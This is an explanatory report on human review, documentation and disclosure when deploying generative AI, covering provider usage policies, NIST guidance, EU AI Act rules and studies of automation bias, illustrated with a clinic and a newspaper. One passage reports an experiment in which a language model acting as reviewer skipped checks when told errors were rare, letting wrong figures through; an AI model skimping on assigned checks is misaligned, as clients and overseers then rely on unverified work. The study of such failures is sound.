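# Human review and transparency in the responsible deployment of generative AI

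## What do the recommendations ask of those who deploy generative AI?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. A large language model, the kind that writes text, learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and composes an answer by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its answers are usually fluent whether or not they have any basis, so a false statement reads much like a true one.

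A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system in its own work. If a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients' questions and signs them with the clinic's name, the company behind the model is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

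Since 2022, companies, international bodies and governments have published much advice on using generative AI responsibly, and most of it is about human review, documentation and disclosure. Human review means that a competent person examines the substance of an output and can change or reject it. Documentation is a written record of what a system is, how it was tested, where it fails and how it is used. Disclosure means telling people that AI made or changed what they see, or that they are dealing with an AI. In a clinic that uses AI to draft replies to patients, a doctor or nurse reads each draft before it is sent, someone records what sort of message the model gets wrong, and the patient is told that AI helped write the reply.

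### Four sets of recommendations, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, three companies that sell access to language models (Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs) issued a joint statement, which OpenAI published as *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It deals mainly with documentation. It recommends that companies record known weaknesses, such as bias or the ability to produce insecure code, and add safety advice for particular models and uses, because prevention cannot always rule out harm. Companies should also publish usage guidelines naming the domains that need "extra scrutiny", and tell the public what they learn about safety and misuse. The statement does not call for anyone to read individual outputs before they go out, or to tell recipients that a model wrote them. It mentions people who review outputs only as workers whose conditions the companies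 should look after.

The World Economic Forum's *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023) lists thirty recommendations from a meeting of more than 100 researchers, executives and officials in San Francisco. Recommendations 9 and 10 call for audits that trace a system from its training data to its use, and for records of how companies generate content. Recommendation 11 is that people in virtual environments should know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Recommendation 13 calls for a "step-by-step review process". The participants meant checks on whole models and products before and after launch, led by an independent auditor and modelled on clinical trials or car manufacturing. These checks are different from having a person review each output. A clinic using a drafting tool that had passed them all could still send a patient a message with the wrong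 dose if nobody read it first.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in July 2024 with its Generative AI Profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), a companion to its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST says the profile's working group concentrated on governance, content provenance (where content came from), testing before deployment, and "incident disclosure", which means reporting failures rather than telling patients about AI. The profile contains more than 200 suggested actions and twelve categories of risk, according to the website AgentCertified. One category is "Confabulation", NIST's word for confident falsehood. Another, "Human-AI Configuration", covers trouble in how people and systems work together and is the closest to the clinic's problem of a busy doctor faced with a plausible draft.

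American states have also been writing recommendations. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed the 18 that had published reports. These reports cover AI in general, not just generative AI, and give human review more prominence than the recommendations discussed so far. Georgia's committee wanted the state to encourage "human-in-the-loop" arrangements, in which a person reviews each output before it takes effect, and "human-on-the-loop" ones, in which a person supervises the system's overall behaviour. New Jersey told agencies to keep humans "actively involved". Texas proposed transparency standards for high-risk AI in the private sector, along with compulsory risk assessments. Half of the state reports named a lack of transparency or interpretability as a risk, compared with a third of the research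 documents in the same study.

### Why the three belong together

Suppose the clinic's AI provider has published a warning that the model tends to overlook kidney function when it discusses drug doses. A nurse who has read the warning will check the patient's blood results before reading the draft, while one who hasn't may check only tone and spelling. Even the first nurse will miss some errors (researchers have run experiments on AI-drafted patient messages to measure how many), and then only the patient can catch them. A patient who knows that AI drafted the message and sees that the dose differs from the one on the bottle has a reason to call. If the clinic records the call and reports it to the provider, the provider can improve the next version of the warning.

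*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on who answers for language models' mistakes, works through a similar case. A clinician asks for a summary of a patient's options for blood thinners, strikes out one unsupported sentence and records why. The case is hypothetical, but it shows how little each practice does alone. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that documentation is the cheapest safeguard and the easiest to mistake for accountability.

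The clinic can order its own staff to review and disclose, but the most useful documentation has to come from the provider, which it has no authority over. The clinic can choose another model, bargain for better contract terms or rely on whatever providers must publish by law. Chaturvedi and colleagues judge that accountability most often breaks down at this boundary between provider and deployer.

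### From advice to contract terms

Providers also set requirements for deployers through contract terms. A clinic that ignores a provider's usage policy can lose access to the model, while ignoring NIST's profile does not in itself breach a contract.

Of the two best-known providers, Anthropic has the more exact wording. Its *Usage Policy* lists eleven "High-risk Areas", including law, medicine, credit, housing and employment. (The current text took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy.) When a deployer uses Claude to produce a recommendation in one of these areas, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" it, "with the authority to change or modify it", before an individual receives it as advice or anyone acts on it as a decision. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output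 in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The deployer must also tell the individual clearly that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name Claude.

For the clinic, the line runs through the middle of the outbox:

- A message that interprets a blood test, or tells a patient to halve a dose, needs both a qualified reviewer and a disclosure.
- A general explanation of how statins work needs neither, because it applies nothing to the patient's own circumstances.
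- A message explaining a diagnosis that the doctor has already given is also exempt, as long as it adds no new recommendation.
- Where the law permits, the clinic may let the system admit a patient to a care programme without review, since the decision is wholly in the patient's favour. It may not let the system turn one away.
- If patients chat with the system directly, the clinic must tell them that they are talking to an AI, at the start of each session or in the interface.

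Anthropic developed this wording gradually. An earlier version required a qualified professional to review "any content" before it reached consumers, but did not say that the reviewer could change it. In 2025, Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* that the high-risk requirements covered output meant for consumers, not dealings between businesses.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, are briefer. They forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and list medicine among those areas. They also forbid tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The first clause does not specify the reviewer's qualifications or powers, and the second depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate".

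The two companies differ on disclosure. OpenAI's usage policies don't explicitly require telling a patient that AI took part. They do ban deceit and impersonation, so a clinic that pretended a nurse had written the message would be in breach, but one that sent it without mentioning AI apparently would not. According to an unofficial copy of the *Usage policies* from 2023, OpenAI used to require consumer-facing medical, legal and financial services to warn users that AI was involved and had limits. Two other OpenAI documents still address disclosure. The *Sharing & publication policy*, an older document that mentions GPT-3, tells people who publish AI-assisted writing to make the AI's role impossible to miss and requires a human to take ultimate responsibility. The rules for the ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, prohibit "misrepresenting or concealing the role of AI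 technology".

OpenAI's rules also depend on the kind of account. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, forbid using output about a person to make medical or other important decisions about that person. The clause has no exception for reviewed output, so a doctor who used a personal ChatGPT account to decide a patient's treatment could break it even after checking the output carefully. A clinic with a business account comes under OpenAI's *Business terms*, which make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate".

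In *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers of this kind to shift liability onto users. A patient is still better off with a reviewer than without one, but the shift in liability may help explain what the clauses require and what they omit. Neither usage policy requires the clinic to record who reviewed what, and the terms the three companies impose on customers barely mention documentation, which they emphasized in 2022. Enforcement also looks hard. Anthropic monitors use of its models and can suspend a customer, but any review of the draft by the doctor happens inside the clinic.

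### Detectors of origin and detectors of error

Software can help with both review and disclosure, with different tools for each. An AI-content detector estimates whether AI made or changed a piece of content. Some detectors check for a mark left by the generating system, such as a watermark (an imperceptible pattern in the content). Others, called forensic detectors, use features of the content alone. An error detector estimates whether an AI output is false or unsupported, not who or what wrote it.

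Chaturvedi and colleagues give a worked example of error detection with two signals. First, the software puts the same clinical question to the model ten times and groups the answers by meaning. If seven answers agree, two share a second meaning and one has a third, the entropy, a measure of their spread, is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Full agreement would score 0 and an even three-way split about 1.10, so these answers vary enough to warrant a check. Second, the software compares the answer with a trusted source such as a clinical guideline. If the guideline supports three of the answer's four claims, the score is 0.75, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.85 would send the answer to a reviewer. The first method misses errors that the model repeats consistently, and the second works only when a guideline covers the question.

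An AI-content detector would not help the clinic here, because the clinic already knows that AI drafts its messages and needs to check whether the dose is right. A flag for AI origin is no evidence of error, since a nurse can write a wrong dose and a model can write a flawless message. Even when a message passes an error check, the patient may still have needed to be told that it came from AI. Error detectors are therefore suited to review, and AI-content detectors are suited to disclosure because they can sometimes expose AI use that nobody admitted.

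### The unspecified human in the loop

In *Responsible and safe use*, a page of tips for ChatGPT users, OpenAI advises, "Keep a human in the loop for important work." Much of the scholarly literature is hardly more precise. Chaturvedi and colleagues examined 122 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to March 2026 and concluded that writers refer to a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information or with what authority. They report this as a pattern but do not say how many of the studies it applies to.

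Migineishvili and colleagues found much the same thing in the state reports, a very different kind of document. Committees used "high-risk", "misuse" and "transparency" in their recommendations without working definitions. Oregon's report called for a framework to determine which uses need a human in the loop, which is sensible but postpones the question. Colorado's report at least acknowledged that the state had to define "consequential decisions" more specifically.

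In the clinic, each omission leaves room for a different shortcut. The nurse might check only the wording of the drafts, not their medical content. She might review a sample at the end of the week instead of checking each message before it is sent. She might see only the draft and an "approve" button, without the patient's chart or original question. She might be allowed to reject drafts but be criticized when the queue grows. A clinic that took all these shortcuts and one that took none could both truthfully report a human in the loop.

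Drafters of general guidance can partly defend leaving out the conditions for proper review, because they write for hospitals, banks and newspapers at once. Chaturvedi and colleagues accept that any common template will specify too little for each sector. They also point to a less comfortable reason for the omission, that thorough review reduces the efficiency that justified the system. Setting out the conditions for proper review would make that loss of efficiency explicit.

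Anthropic's clause shows that a provider can still be fairly specific. It specifies what the person reviews (the recommendation), when (before delivery or action) and with what authority (to change it), but not what information the reviewer must have. A doctor who approves forty drafts in a row without opening a chart has arguably complied, unless "meaningfully", which Anthropic does not define, rules that out. The EU's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, give "human review" a separate legal meaning.

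## What must a person do for it to count as human review?

"In the loop" describes where a person stands in a process. It doesn't describe what the person does there, and two other positions are possible. In the clinic that uses AI to draft replies to patients, the three would look like this:

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the person sees | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
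| In the loop | A nurse approves each draft before the clinic sends it | One draft at a time, plus the patient's chart if she opens it | That message, before the patient gets it |
| On the loop | A nurse watches messages go out and steps in when something looks wrong | A stream of messages, or only those that trigger an alert | Any message she catches in time, or the whole system |
| Over the loop | The medical director decides what kinds of message the system may send and audits the results every month | Totals, complaints and a sample of old messages | Future messages of the same kind, but none that have already gone |

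Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use all three terms, while many writers use only "in the loop" and "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines those two causally. A person is in the loop if the output cannot take effect without her. She is on the loop if the process would finish without her, but she can prevent, change or override the result. By this definition, a compulsory sign-off puts the nurse in the loop even if she clicks "approve" forty times without reading anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who check an AI's answers to students, states that an approval step passed as a matter of routine, such as hers, supplies no oversight at all.

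Monitoring can count as human review even if the person never intervenes. Baum and Laux point out that a nurse who monitors messages and never stops one still matters if she would have stopped a bad one. But the log can be empty whether the nurse was attentive or absent.

What people miss also depends on how much detail they see. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), someone who approves an AI agent's overall plan for a task with many steps cannot catch a mistake in one of its details, while someone who sees every step may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. The paper recommends measuring how many errors people detect, how well they intervene and how long they take, since the presence of an approval button is very little evidence of effective review.

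In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop, who supervises the system rather than approving each output. One participant from the energy industry spoke of building confidence until companies could "incrementally release the human". Another, who worked on defence surveillance, did not have that option because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable the system is. The shift could create legal problems in other fields too, because most of the legal tests that follow count a person's involvement only if they act before the output takes effect.

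### The EU's test for published text

The most precise of these tests comes from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-written or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need no label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. A separate exemption covers text that the law authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain each condition, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the conditions mean.

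The rule does not cover the clinic's messages to patients, because private professional correspondence is not "published". It would cover an article on the clinic's website comparing diets for a particular disease, a weather service's storm warning on social media, or a listed company's report to investors. It does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

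Human review, as the European Commission defines it, is a "deliberate examination of the substance" by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement about the subject. Checking the facts is the minimum. Editorial control, the alternative, means that a responsible editor actually exercises control over the text, with authority to approve, alter or reject it on grounds of substance, such as an untrustworthy source. Several things that a busy publisher might like to count do not qualify:

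- correcting spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy
- running the text through an automated review
- giving a quick approval without engaging with the substance

The second item rules out relying on over-the-loop arrangements alone, since a policy and a monthly audit don't involve examining each article. The third rules out using an AI system as the reviewer. One of the Commission's examples of failure is a site where a second AI system edits the articles and a human then checks the grammar.

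A publisher also loses the exception if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The text then counts as AI-generated again.

An individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold editorial responsibility, which covers both the review and the publication. The European Commission says the holder's identity and contact details should be public and easy to find, for instance in a website's legal information or a book's edition notice.

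The definitions include the power to change or reject a text under editorial control but not under human review, so on a literal reading an expert who checks every fact but cannot alter a word has still reviewed it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, repeats the definition of human review but omits the fact-checking minimum, so publishers should be careful about relying on it. The same page lists the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

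### One summary, three outcomes

The European Commission gives examples of text that needs a label unless someone reviews it. One is an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council's decision. Suppose the article reports that the council voted to close the public library on Mondays from January, but the summary reads, "The council has voted to close the public library from January."

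A sub-editor moves a comma in the summary and approves it. This grammar check and cursory approval don't count as human review or editorial control. The publishing company accepts legal responsibility, but the exception also requires review or control, so the newspaper must label the summary. The label would satisfy Article 50(4), but readers would still think they were losing their library.

Now suppose that an editor who covers local politics compares the summary with the article and the council's minutes. She sees that the library will stay open on other days and restores the words "on Mondays". She also had the authority to withdraw the summary. The publishing company holds editorial responsibility and gives its contact details on the site. The summary needs no label, and would have needed none even if the model had been right and the editor had changed nothing, because the test is whether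 she examined the substance.

That evening the web team uses the model to shorten the summary for the home page, and the model drops "on Mondays" again. Because this changes the meaning after sign-off, the newspaper must review the new version or label it. If an AI tool only removed a stray space, the newspaper would presumably not have to do either, because the Commission limits the rule to "substantive" interventions.

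The Commission does not say which sources the editor must consult. Comparing the summary with the newspaper's own article would catch the missing Mondays but not a mistake by the reporter. Going back to the minutes takes longer, and for harder material the extra time is the main obstacle. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, contrasts checking a specialised tool's score with reviewing a long, fluent analysis by a general-purpose model. An officer only has to judge whether the score makes sense given what else is known about the case, but meaningful review of the analysis takes the time and expertise that the tool was supposed to free up. An editor could check the library summary in perhaps five minutes, while checking a summary of the council's 300-page budget could take most of the day that the newspaper hoped to save.

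### What the publisher has to write down

Deployers can sign the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary way of showing that they follow the labelling rules. Independent experts drew it up and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, as Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reported. Its second section is for deployers. Media companies that already work under editorial standards and media regulation may rely on their existing procedures. All other signatories need a policy for human review or editorial control before publication, in proportion to their size. The policy must include:

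- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the measures and staff that the organisation devotes to review

Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. More generally, they keep a written account, which may include real examples, of how they label content, and make sure that the staff and contractors involved know the rules. If someone reports a missing or wrong label and backs up the report, signatories must investigate and correct any breach without undue delay.

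The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explicitly states that signatories do not have to document individual reviews, though they may record more about the nature of a review or the AI's part in a text. A company that publishes local news summaries could therefore show an inspector a sound policy and the names of two competent editors without being able to show that either editor had read a particular summary. Deployers who don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way and, according to the European Commission, may receive more requests for information.

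### Decisions about people

The Article 50(4) test applies to text, but data protection law has a related test for decisions, such as whether to hire someone or grant a loan. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when an organisation can make decisions about a person by technical means without meaningful human involvement. Having only a nominal human decision-maker can lead to a large fine. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an 825 million euro fine on Uber to Article 22.

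The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps the concept of a solely automated decision, which it defines as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". But its new provisions, in effect since 5 February 2026, replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system built on safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. In practice, according to Chambers' article for employers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have authority to change the outcome.

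The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has yet to finalise its guidance on automated decisions. It published a draft for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, and still called the guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. Organisations would benefit from more detail, because the ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reported evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

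California's rules are more specific than either. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that this means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. According to another law firm's summary, Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and weigh it with other information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses have to be ready by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2026).

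Suppose a recruiter uses software that ranks 300 applicants, and she rejects the bottom 250 after looking only at the ranking. She fails California's test, even though she made the decision herself and could have made a different one. To pass, she would have to know what the ranking measures and read the applications. Anthropic's contract clause does not require her to look beyond the output.

The tests also differ in the expertise they require. The EU's test for published text requires knowledge of the subject, and California's requires knowledge of how to read the tool's output. A reviewer probably needs both. An expert on local politics may not know that a model tends to drop qualifiers such as "on Mondays", and someone who knows the model well may not notice that the council has no power to close a library.

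All these rules give organisations an incentive to claim that a person was involved, because human involvement exempts a text from the labelling duty or a decision from the restrictions on automated decisions. An organisation gains most when it spends almost nothing on that involvement.

### Article 14: oversight as a duty

Article 14 of the AI Act has no such way out. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and the provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

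- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

An overseer can have all of these abilities without examining a given output. Someone on the loop could satisfy the article, but would not meet the test for unlabelled text by reviewing the text only after publication. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they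 may waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's division of responsibility between providers and deployers works for automation bias. The Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but its causes include the context in which people work, such as a queue of forty drafts in the clinic, and providers don't control that. Laux and Ruschemeier also find the duty hard to enforce. An inspector can check for a warning on the screen, but can't easily establish whether a nurse was aware of the bias.

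None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I). Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, lists a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

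### Can review stand in for disclosure?

The exception in Article 50(4), by contrast, is already in use. The obvious objection is that it removes the label without giving readers anything visible in its place. A reader who finds the library summary unlabelled cannot tell whether a journalist wrote it, a model wrote it and an editor checked it, or a model wrote it and the newspaper broke the law. A regulator who asks for proof may get only the newspaper's general procedures.

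Review and disclosure also serve different purposes. The European Commission says that telling people when content comes from AI helps them make informed decisions. The editor's check makes the summary more accurate but doesn't show readers where it came from, so it doesn't help a reader who would rather not get news from a language model at all.

Defenders of the exception can answer that it gives readers someone to hold to account. A publisher that relies on it takes ultimate legal responsibility for the text and the review, and should say publicly how to reach whoever holds that responsibility, so that readers know where to complain if the summary is wrong. A label by itself doesn't provide this, and a careless publisher could treat it as a disclaimer. Newspaper readers already rely on similar accountability for articles that people write. They rarely know which editor checked a story,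 but they trust that the publisher faces consequences for errors.

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability needs at least one person who has both decisive control over an outcome and an informed understanding of it, and that a generative model cannot fill that role. The editor who read the minutes and could have pulled the summary meets this standard. The publishing company's directors may hold editorial responsibility without having seen the text, in which case they would have control but not an informed understanding. The Commission lets the reviewer and the holder of responsibility be different people, so the defence works only if the reviewer actually did the review, which outsiders cannot check.

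The answer is therefore fairly convincing for a local newspaper with a reputation in the town. It is much weaker for a site that publishes hundreds of AI articles a day under a company name that nobody recognises, and in both cases somebody has to notice the error first. A short log of who reviewed which version, and when, would help a good deal, because a regulator could compare it with the published text and see whether anything had changed after sign-off. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* left such records optional, perhaps with the press in mind, since the same commitment protects editorial independence and journalists' sources. A log of names and times need not reveal a source, though it would add work for small publishers. It also would not tell readers whether AI wrote what they are reading.

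## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A log of reviews would show that someone opened a draft, but not whether she would have noticed a wrong dose in it. Researchers test that by planting errors in AI output and counting how many of them reviewers find. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues ran such a test in a situation very like the clinic's. They gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. The doctors could edit the drafts before sending them, but left most of the errors in.

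Those doctors were reviewing the text, and they had the training to recognise the errors and the power to change every word. More authority would probably not have helped much, because the checking itself is difficult.

### Why fluent text is hard to check

Automation bias is part of the reason human reviewers miss errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is for the result.

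*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security holes in software, takes from earlier research a distinction between errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. A nurse makes an error of commission if she sends a draft that wrongly tells a patient to take two tablets instead of one. She makes an error of omission if the draft doesn't mention that the new medicine clashes with an old one and she doesn't think of it either. Omissions are probably harder to catch in fluent text, since there is no wrong sentence to notice.

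The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it. The simulated product suggested only a category, without the fluent prose of a language model. The review calls it plausible that a language model's assured tone makes the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

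A radiologist checking a suggested rating makes one judgement, whereas a nurse checking a draft letter has to judge every claim in it. If a draft makes 12 factual claims and she needs 30 seconds to check each against the chart or a guideline, the review takes six minutes, and she could perhaps have written a shorter reply herself in four. Forty such drafts would take her four hours, so she will check some claims and take the rest on trust. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to the software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

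Clinics that have tried AI drafts report a similar effect on workload. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices concluded that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. The editing shows that clinicians read the drafts, but not that they caught the errors, because adding a greeting counts as an edit just as correcting a dose does.

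Managers can make the problem worse. The consultancy BCG points out that companies often adopt generative AI to save time, and they often set efficiency targets before anyone knows how long a thorough review takes. Staff who fear being blamed for delays then skim the output.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in visual search tasks such as screening luggage for weapons. Tiredness also makes reviewers miss more. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants judging news texts improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30.

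A reviewer who believes that errors are rare also has a sensible reason to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates this reason by using a language model as the reviewer and stating the drawbacks of checking in its instructions. When told the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. A model's behaviour is weak evidence about a nurse's, but a nurse who has read 200 sound drafts in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be sound.

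Most experiments present errors far more often than a good model makes them. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), for instance, asked 24 people to judge 15 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, seven of which contained planted errors. Participants who find a mistake in the second answer will look for one in the third. Reviewers therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in experiments, where catch rates are already low.

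### Noticing an error and acting on it

Training does not seem to solve the problem. In a randomised trial from June to August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

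*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given the altered suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases. The figures for the other doctors were 84.9% and 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed suggestions, so the effect in those three was probably larger.

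The trial compared bad suggestions with good ones, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. It used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the model's age matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors themselves to test the doctors.

*Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment from November, helps show where review fails. Participants read text from a language model, some of it with planted faults, and could ask for changes. They reported noticing the specific fault in 50% of the faulty responses but named it in their request in only 38%. They named 72% of the faults they had noticed and at most 4% of the rest. Nearly all the faults they named, about 36 of the 38 percentage points, were therefore ones they had reported noticing.

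Participants who only suspected that something was wrong still agreed with the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, hardly less than the 92% for people who had noticed nothing. A clinic might do better to give the nurse a "not sure" button that sends the draft to a doctor, so that she can stop it without proving an error.

In some conversations in the same experiment, the model asked clarifying questions before it answered. Participants then named the fault in only 30% of the faulty responses. The figure was 23% for faults close to the subject of a question and 37% for other faults in those conversations. People who have just told a model what they want may assume that the response follows their instructions. The drop in how often participants noticed faults, from 50% to 40%, could be due to chance.

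### When the reviewer makes the output worse

A reviewer can also make a correct output wrong. To find out whether human review helps overall, researchers compare how the person alone, the AI alone and the two together score on the same task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is roughly a reviewer's position. The paper measures differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

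Which of them was better alone made a large difference. In one set of experiments that the meta-analysis describes, researchers used the same design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors hypothesize that people are better at judging when to overrule an AI if they are good at the task themselves. In their account, people who knew birds could tell when the AI was wrong about one, while people who were poor at spotting fake reviews were also poor at judging when to overrule the AI, so the combined score was lower than the AI's alone. The pooled results fit this hypothesis. When the person was stronger than the AI, the two together scored 0.46 higher than the person alone, and when the AI was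 stronger, they scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

Most of those systems were not generative. In an October update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, using 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, almost entirely different studies from before. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 effects, because few researchers test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Results also varied enormously between studies.

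The averages don't show that the clinic should let the model send its own messages, because they don't measure how serious the remaining mistakes are. Preventing one overdose may justify a hundred needless edits. The averages do suggest that the clinic should choose reviewers who are better than the model at what they are checking. A nurse who knows that the patient lives alone and forgets tablets can check whether a message takes that into account. If the model is better than she is at spotting drug interactions, asking her to second-guess it on those may do harm.

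### Invented citations in courts and a government report

The largest public record of AI errors that nobody caught in time comes from lawyers' court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material AI made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Around May 2025 it held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company.

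That is a seventeenfold rise in under a year and a half, but it isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out mere accusations and necessarily misses fabrications that no one noticed. More lawyers now use AI and more judges look for its mistakes, which has presumably pushed the number up.

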